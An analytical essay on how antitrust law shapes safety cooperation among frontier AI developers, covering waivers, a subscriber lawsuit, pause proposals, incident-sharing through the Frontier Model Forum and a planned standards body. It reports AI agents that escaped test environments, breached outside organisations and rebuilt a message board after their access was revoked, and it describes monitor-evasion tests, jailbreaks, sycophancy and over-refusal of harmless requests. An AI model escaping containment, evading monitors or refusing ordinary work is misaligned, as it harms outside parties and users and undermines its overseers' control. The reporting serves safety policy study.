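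The FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the FTC voted 3–2 and that Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, voted against. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who also voted against, complained that businesses would be left "grasping in the dark".

On 23 February 2026, the DOJ and FTC asked the public for ideas for new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They were still revising the old text in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked its panel in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. By late November, they appear to have issued neither new general guidelines nor any guidance specific to AI.

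A company can describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the agreement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. These letters suit well-defined projects, such as a shared test or a channel for reporting incidents. Mondaq notes, though, that such guidance governs only the agencies' own decisions. State prosecutors and private plaintiffs can still sue, and a court may find the agencies' view persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

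A letter's durability also depends on the officials who wrote it staying in office. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division stepped down in February and that President Trump nominated Adam Candeub for the post in July. In between, Omeed Assefi ran the division as acting head, and by September Stanley Woodward was in charge.

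Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives stronger protection. It allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let firms coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The Act would be an awkward fit for a slowdown, because Congress wrote it mainly to increase production.

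In the European Union, a 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research agreements if competing partners have a combined market share of no more than 25 per cent. The leading American developers together would probably exceed that share. The exemption also excludes agreements that limit the partners' output, with some exceptions, or stop them from doing independent research in unrelated fields. For common standards, the Commission's guidelines favour open participation, a transparent procedure, fair access to the standard and no obligation to comply with it.

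An agreement outside these categories can still be lawful under Article 101 if it meets four conditions:

- It brings technical or economic progress.
- It gives consumers a fair share of the benefit.
- It restricts nothing that it doesn't have to.
- It leaves real competition in the market.

Under EU law, companies have to judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful, and they risk a fine of up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover if they get it wrong. Europe might be slightly more open than the United States to a safety argument. The Commission's guidelines allow companies to count some benefits to society, such as cleaner air, if the affected customers share in them, and AI users would share in the benefit of avoiding a disaster. Nobody has tried this argument for an AI slowdown, and the Commission would need persuading, because its competition chief thinks competition itself makes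 AI less risky, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield made the first thorough study of these conflicts in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mostly under EU law, when the discussion was still largely hypothetical. They found that several kinds of cooperation then proposed by safety researchers conflicted with competition law, but thought careful design could reduce most of the conflicts. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) addresses the same problem in the United States. He thinks fear of antitrust scrutiny could deter joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources even when they are clearly beneficial, and he wants American policy to accommodate them without abandoning its core principles.

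### The dispute over a waiver

Dario Amodei raised the issue publicly on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays. He asked the government to mediate safety talks between laboratories, or at least to allow them, which he thought would require "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

OpenAI didn't think it needed an exemption. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but saw no reason to wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs its global policy, said three days after the essay that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos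 de la IA*, he cited airlines as an industry whose competitors help one another with safety.

Ferguson argued that companies asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time are asking for barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He described this as his personal opinion, in remarks carried by The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly objected to large companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver. Lawmakers raised this concern too, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

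Two former enforcers were also unpersuaded. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Antitrust Division, said genuine safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, writing from private practice, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

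Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of cooperation. Lehane and Kanter are right that companies can share vulnerabilities and run joint tests without a waiver, provided they take reasonable care. But Amodei also wants the industry to coordinate its pace, and their assurance that existing law can handle legitimate cooperation doesn't help him if that law would prohibit such coordination. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, had already warned in June that antitrust law might prevent a verified joint pause, after Anthropic raised the idea.

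Woodward was more welcoming than Ferguson. On 17 September he said that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to cover AI, and that any frontier laboratory with a concern could have a meeting. None had yet asked for one. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators. They wanted a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond Amodei's narrow waiver.

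Most of the experts whose answers the Chamber of Commerce published on 17 November opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance. Several suggested business review letters, and one hoped for prompt replies. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or say how many answered, so their answers are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

A waiver from the agencies would still leave companies exposed to private lawsuits. According to Mondaq, an agency can't create a new statutory exemption, so only Congress could reliably protect companies from these suits. The first one came six days after Amodei's essay.

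### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, on behalf of all paying subscribers. According to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day he published it, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. They do not object to each company slowing down on its own.

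The plaintiffs still need evidence of an actual agreement, which American courts require. Competitors can make similar public statements, or even behave similarly, without having made one. The plaintiffs also still need to show that they lost something. Legal 500 describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The AI subscribers would similarly need to identify better models that the alleged pact kept from them, even though the companies released several flagship models in November.

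SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants in the antitrust class action and invoke arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused the separation. That ruling doesn't decide whether there was an agreement. Even a weak case can make companies more cautious, because it costs money to defend and may require them to hand over internal messages about safety talks.

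### Whether any promise to slow down binds anyone

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggests a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. This is a statement of intent, since OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies and no outsider has an obvious right to enforce the promise. The promise alone is not an agreement with a competitor, but carrying it out would require one and might amount to a merger.

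A company can easily change a promise it has made to itself, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety policy, used to commit it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change makes sense in a race, but it removes the pledge when competition is close, which is when safety is likely to suffer most.

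The most detailed proposal for a mutual promise is *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. It works in five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability, and the developers put adequate precautions in place.
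5. Work resumes only when the precautions meet the agreed standard.

An agreement to pause only after a failed test, and only on related work, is narrower than a general slowdown. A court would probably see it more favourably than a fixed timetable, although the companies would still be agreeing to stop.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of running a pause scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire a single auditor to test everyone's models, or obey a law that requires the pause. They name antitrust as a serious obstacle. Voluntary pausing is the safest legally, but it binds no one. A signed agreement may not bind developers either, because a company that wanted to leave could argue that the agreement was an illegal restraint of trade, which courts do not enforce. The participants could also be sued for making the agreement.

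A shared auditor helps only if it limits what the companies learn about each other. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a case against Atlantic City casinos that had allegedly sent private price and occupancy data to the same software company and followed its recommendations. A year earlier, a different appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar claim about Las Vegas hotels, and its rulings bind the California court hearing the subscribers' case. An auditor that reports only whether a model failed and which precautions are needed exposes its clients to less legal risk than one that passes on their test scores and launch plans.

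The 2026 calls to slow down are looser still. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories, argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026). The signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

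Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators embedded inside each company, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Each company can do this alone, so it carries little antitrust risk. Coordination on pace requires an agreement, and even Amodei's public call for it could carry legal risk, because the FTC has in the past treated a public invitation to collude as an offence even when nobody accepted.

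Not every large developer wants to coordinate. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. Meta is free to make or reverse that decision. If the other American companies slowed down without Meta, Meta would gain ground on them.

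A law would avoid most of these problems. Companies that obey a legal limit on pace haven't made an agreement with each other, and none could opt out when the limit became inconvenient. They can also campaign for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims even when the lobbyists would profit. On that reasoning, the July letter, which called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, is legally safer than any pact between the companies. The subscribers' complaint nevertheless cites the letter as evidence that the coordination began months before September.

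## Sharing warnings and setting common standards between companies

Warning a rival about a danger carries little risk under competition law, and the largest American developers have had a formal channel for doing so since March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) runs the channel. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum also funds outside safety research through its AI Safety Fund, but of its activities, the warning channel comes closest to the shared knowledge of a merged laboratory.

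### How the Forum passes on a warning

The Forum began informally. When Anthropic published several ways of jailbreaking models, which means getting a model to ignore its safeguards, Forum staff made sure that researchers at the other member companies heard about them. They then spent about a year with the members' experts and lawyers deciding what companies could safely tell each other. The result, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, was a voluntary agreement that every member signed. It covers three categories:

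- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt the model, such as jailbreaks or harmful examples planted in its training data.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or tamper with it. Members can share the names of suspected attackers, the routes they use and the technical traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or acting with a high degree of autonomy.

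From the Forum's public descriptions, a warning travels roughly like this:

1. A member finds something and decides whether to tell the others. Nothing obliges it to.
2. It checks that the information fits one of the three categories, which the Forum kept narrow so that the channel would deal only with serious risks to national security and public safety.
3. It sends the information through the Forum's confidential system, which is meant to protect trade secrets and keep the exchange within antitrust law. Only member companies can receive it.
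4. Each recipient decides what to do. The Forum mentions no deadline for sending a warning and no duty to act on one.
5. Forum staff use some of the material to write common guidance, for example on how a model should answer questions about biology or hacking that could serve good or bad ends.

The members-only rule excludes governments, universities and security firms. It also excludes every Chinese developer and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which was the only major American frontier laboratory outside the Forum in July 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 describes plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies, and to open more channels to governments where needed.

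The same update reported that members had "successfully shared" information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It gave no numbers, and an outsider cannot tell how many warnings members have sent, whether all six have sent any, how long a warning takes to arrive, or whether one has ever led a recipient to change a model. The Forum has good reason to keep the contents secret, since a collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but it could publish a yearly count and a typical delay without revealing them.

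Warnings about dangerous capabilities need the most care. A company that warns its rivals about a new hacking ability also reveals something about how strong its next model is, which can make a close race more dangerous.

The Forum's channel is also separate from any duty to tell the authorities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the slides for a May 2026 workshop at the US standards agency, distinguishes three activities. Information sharing is a continuous exchange in many directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body within a fixed time after something has gone wrong, and the Forum takes no part in it. Incident response is containing the damage as it happens. The slides advise designing sharing schemes so that they don't accidentally trigger reporting duties. The advice makes sense because a company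 will send fewer warnings if each one might start a deadline for reporting to a regulator, but following it leaves the authorities unaware of dangers that six companies may already know about.

An urgent warning from one company to its competitors, of the kind needed in the summer of 2026, fits poorly into this scheme. It has to travel as fast as incident response, but through a channel built for continuous exchange.

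### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents belonging to four of the Forum's six members got into the systems of outside organisations. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Most of the known cases happened during tests of hacking ability that were supposed to stay inside a closed environment.

| Developer | Who was affected | When it happened | When the developer learned | When the public learned |
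|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | From April | Unclear | 30 July |
| OpenAI | RubyGems, a library of free software | May | Unclear | By mid-September |
| Google | Three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI | An Australian Medicare data portal | June | Unclear | Late September |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Outside systems, in a contractor's test | Unclear | Unclear | 4 August |
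| Meta | One outside service | Unclear | Unclear | First week of August |

The Hugging Face breach came to light first, and Hugging Face announced it. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company worked out only four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #79* reports an earlier sign of trouble on 4 July, when the agents' changes to an internal system caused an outage. OpenAI withdrew the access they had gained, removed their shared message board and continued training. Within days the agents had built another board, and they later attacked Hugging Face.

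There is no public sign that OpenAI told the other Forum members about the outage. If it had told them on 4 July, they would have had nearly four weeks to check their own agents before Anthropic's disclosure.

Anthropic's case began earlier and had a different cause. Its three breaches happened in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Irregular, a security-testing contractor based in Tel Aviv, ran the tests. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that Irregular also ran the environments in Meta's case and in the OpenAI case made public on 4 August. Google's breaches happened in an Irregular test too, so four competitors had bought tests from the same supplier. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an Irregular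 spokesperson confirmed the same security issues were behind Google's incidents and those at other laboratories.

Irregular says it notified the relevant laboratories in late July. This is the only publicly documented warning between organisations, and it came from a contractor. Irregular could see the common fault better than any single customer, but it is not a member of the Forum, whose agreement covers only member companies. Irregular's published account added little. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the account did not state the total number of incidents.

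Google then said nothing publicly about the breaches for about seven weeks. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google told the three affected companies and federal authorities, but confirmed the breaches publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google saw no need for disclosure because its model had done no harm and had stopped once it identified the targets as real. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already described similar failures by then, so Google's silence probably kept little technical knowledge from its rivals. It mainly hid from governments and customers how widespread the problem was.

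The record shows no warnings sent through the Forum, though companies may have sent some confidentially. The dates suggest that the channel achieved little. All four companies belonged to the Forum, and the agreement already covered hacking and model autonomy. But a company could reasonably have thought that the agreement did not cover a faulty test environment, because the flaw is in the model's surroundings and not in the model itself.

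Public disclosure seems to have worked better. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face case, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The breaches at Anthropic and Google had gone unnoticed for months, and a company cannot warn others about a breach it has not noticed. A merged laboratory would have had the same problem, and might well have used Irregular for every test. For faults that nobody has detected, a full merger offers little extra benefit, and money is better spent on monitoring than on a better channel for sharing warnings.

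The Medicare case harmed people outside the industry, who had no channel for warnings. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, an OpenAI agent reached public and non-public files connected with an older data portal in June, but the incident came to light only in late September. The Australian government's review, published on 10 November, made 18 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the government called the disclosure inadequate and said it would legislate to require rapid incident reports and independent evaluations, under a new regulator with significant penalties.

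Existing law did not fill the gap. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research group GovAI, says that Californian officials thought the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons by developers with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants the law to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, protect companies that report early and candidly, and ensure that others learn from each failure. These changes would also improve the Forum's channel, because a company that has to report an incident anyway gains less by hiding it from competitors.

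Any such scheme needs a way to sort the reports it receives. *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* (The Free Press Journal, citing Axios) describes investigations into tens of thousands of cases in which models did something an evaluator would consider a problem. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, and passing all of them to five competitors would make the few serious ones hard to find. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group linked to Nvidia, proposed a separate exchange called SAFE for information about threats from agents. A second exchange could reach companies outside the Forum, but if the two had different members, each might see only part of a pattern.

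### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Companies can learn about one another's failures and still respond in six different ways. A standards body would set a common response. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* sets out the main features:

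- The laboratories would pay for the body, Washington would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board.
- It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from agents.
- Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.
- Once the tests had proved themselves, passing them would become a condition of release in the American market.
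- The rules would cover open and closed models from any country, but not start-ups or academic systems.

Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea, and Musk called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei agreed with the aim but wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, with legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit anything.

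The version that took shape in September has lost its government backing. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of an American news report, says the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. The original report, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), said the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027.

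The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members think the Center lacks the resources to do enough.

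Membership is also unsettled. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta and most developers of open models, which anyone can download, but their models could come under the rules later if they crossed a capability threshold set by the Authority. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has said what the Authority could do to a company that ignored its standards. In July, Hassabis proposed that a developer that failed the tests would eventually lose access to the American market, but only a government can impose that penalty.

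The Authority does not appear to have opened, so accounts that treat it as an existing regulator are premature. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by early December.

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence are moving faster on a second set of promises. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will therefore choose their auditors before any common body exists to certify auditors. Unless the Authority opens soon, it may have to approve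 the auditors its founders have already chosen.

### Two self-regulators with power over their members

FINRA can punish its members because the law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to join. It writes detailed rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion ends a firm's business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government regulator, has to approve most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

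In the 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, failed to act against dealers who were keeping trading costs artificially high for investors. The dealers had too much influence over the association. The SEC, an outside authority with legal power, corrected the problem in 1996 by censuring the association, which had to reform its governance and spend an extra 100 million dollars on enforcement. The planned AI Authority would have no equivalent of the SEC.

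The nuclear industry offers a closer comparison, because it created its self-regulator after a safety warning failed to reach plant operators. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but no warning reached them. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made much the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

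The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO collects reports of unusual events from every plant and circulates the important ones with recommendations. Its inspectors, who include engineers from other companies, later visit each plant to check whether it has acted on the recommendations. The Forum's channel has no such check. INPO also grades every plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, but not with the public.

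The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close every plant. Rees found that much of the institute's influence came from peer pressure, but that this sometimes needed outside support. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, shut the plant after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives left the following year. The industry's own insurer added financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when setting premiums.

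Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s, and the average reactor's output rose from about 56 per cent of its maximum in 1980 to about 90 per cent in 2002. It is unclear how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every nuclear company joined, leaving no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules in the same period. INPO also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant that both INPO and the government had been inspecting, found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure.

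AI developers have some of the same reasons to cooperate. A disaster at one company could bring heavy restrictions on all of them, and the Hugging Face breach led to calls for new laws within weeks. But in 1979 most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so a company could describe its mistakes frankly without losing customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and each could use a rival's admission of a mistake against it. An AI version of INPO would need stricter limits on how members use warnings, and probably stronger outside pressure to share them.

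Before Congress acts, governments could apply such pressure by buying AI only from members in good standing, and insurers could apply it by charging more to developers that refuse inspection. Both would be legally safer than an agreement among the companies to boycott non-members.

### Entrenchment and reputation

Critics inside the industry worry that the Authority will keep competitors out, and developers of open models have the most to fear. Three companies would write the rules and define which models count as frontier, and other developers would have to comply with standards that suit their rivals. Stockbroking gives some support to this worry. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it began in 2007 and about 3,300 in 2023. Small firms often blame the cost of compliance, although electronic trading and mergers also reduced the number.

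Hassabis's design partly answers the objection by exempting start-ups and academic systems, giving independent experts most of the board seats and reserving others for open-source developers. A test that applies only to the most capable models also falls mainly on companies that can afford it. But it isn't clear how much of this survives in the September plan. In stockbroking, competitors are protected because FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval after public comment, so they can object to a body that didn't write the rules. The AI Authority could publish its draft thresholds and invite comments without any new law, and whether its founders are willing to do so would be a good early sign of their intentions.

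If Meta were left out, the founders would face delays and inspections that one of their largest competitors avoided, so they would have a constant reason to keep the standards lenient.

Critics also say that companies set up such bodies mainly to look responsible. Someone who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve anything. The chemical industry provides some evidence for this. American chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a voluntary code, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members' pollution records improved more slowly than those of non-members. The programme had no outside inspections or real penalties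 at the time, so a heavy polluter could join for its reputation and carry on as before.

Supporters can reply that only a voluntary body is possible while Washington is deadlocked, and that its tests and reporting rules could later become law, as Hassabis planned from the start. INPO changed how plants were run even though it kept its grades secret, so publicity isn't essential. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO carried out regular inspections, with consequences for a bad result. Potential sponsors of the Authority could therefore ask whether it can inspect a founding member without that member's consent, and what happens if the member fails the inspection.

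Of the six benefits of a merger, warnings and common standards mainly deliver shared safety knowledge, and the events of 2026 suggest they have delivered only a small part of it so far. Threat warnings also help each company defend itself against thieves another has spotted, although they don't reduce the number of targets. Common tests and auditors would free a few resources by avoiding duplicated work. A review period before release would reduce racing only if every leading developer had to observe it. Neither the Forum nor the Authority as now planned would lengthen anyone's lead or give anyone the power to stop the whole industry. In the five-team race model, warnings that reduced the burden of safety by a fifth would capture one sixth of the benefit of a merger, and nobody has shown that the present channel achieves even that much.

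## Doing safety research jointly

Safety research should produce methods for preventing failures, but rival developers tend to fund too little of it because a company that pays for a finding gets only part of its value. Its competitors get much of the rest for free.

Suppose a better method for detecting when AI models lie would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $20 million, but none of them would spend $10 million alone to gain $4 million. A merged laboratory would fund the work because it would receive the full $20 million. Five separate companies could pay $2 million each and come out $2 million ahead, but any one of them would do better by letting the other four pay, which economists call free-riding.

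The problem is milder for safety than for most research. Some safety work is profitable, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't make things up. A developer also usually gains when its rivals use its safety methods, since a disaster at one company would hurt them all. Unlike a chip maker with a better manufacturing process, an AI company with an inexpensive lie detector for AI models has a reason to give it away, unless the detector also helps to sell its models. It should therefore be easier to persuade companies to publish their safety findings than to share the cost of further research.

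### What can pass between rivals

Published methods are the easiest safety research to share, because a rival's engineers need only the paper. Test suites are almost as easy. Anthropic has released the materials for several of its tests, including SHADE-Arena, in which a model tries to complete a harmful side task without a second model noticing. Findings about a model that anyone can use are also easy to share, since other teams can check them by repeating the experiment.

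A test built at one company can give misleading results when another uses it, though. OpenAI wrote some of its tests by probing its own models for weaknesses, so a rival's model may score well only because it has different weaknesses. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios are likewise biased towards Claude's known faults. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a certain kind of misbehaviour, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies.

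Some research needs things a developer won't share with a competitor: unreleased models, intermediate versions saved during training, training data, and the private reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI has agreed to open much of this to four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No developer is known to have offered a rival the same access. Doing so would reveal how strong its next model is, and antitrust lawyers would object. Competitors therefore mostly do joint research on models that are already on sale, but the most dangerous models may do harm before they go on sale.

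### The cross-evaluation of 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic made the most direct attempt at joint testing, in June and early July 2025. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and both published the results on 27 August. They used the ordinary paid interface for software developers, and each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters so that the tests could run. They showed each other their findings before publication to catch misunderstandings.

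Anthropic's half is the subject of Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The most laborious test worked like this:

1. Researchers wrote about 250 short descriptions of situations worth probing.
2. A version of Claude trained to help without refusing played the user, and invented the company, files and tools around the model under test.
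3. Each model went through about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.
4. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations without knowing which company's model it was reading, except when a model gave itself away.

The reasoning model o3, which works through a problem before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's best models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with harmful requests. They helped simulated users plan attacks on sporting events or shop for nuclear materials, often after one direct request, when the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model) encouraged such help. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. In the worst cases, models at first questioned a user's apparent delusions but ended up encouraging them. o3 also refused harmless requests most often,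 in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

OpenAI (2025) found that the two Claude models were very good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. Without access to a browser, they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of factual questions. This prevented many false answers but made the models much less useful, and the answers they did give were still often wrong.

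All these comparisons are rough. Anthropic's test harness described tools to the OpenAI models in an unfamiliar way, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 per cent of transcripts. In one jailbreak test, mistakes by OpenAI's automatic grader accounted for the Claude models' apparent weakness.

The exercise seems to have changed little in the models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities, and it had already released GPT-5 before the reports came out. The companies learned more about their tests. Anthropic found ways to improve its own, and OpenAI found that standard testing software would make the exercise easier to repeat and thought government institutes were well placed to provide it.

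Bowman and colleagues expected exercises like this to remain "a small part" of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and need expertise in the other company's models. They thought releasing test materials publicly would scale better.

The two companies do not appear to have repeated the exchange. The nearest successor, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), follows that advice. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, the British government's testing body) and elsewhere used Petri, Anthropic's free auditing tool, to test 14 models from six developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, without needing a rival's cooperation.

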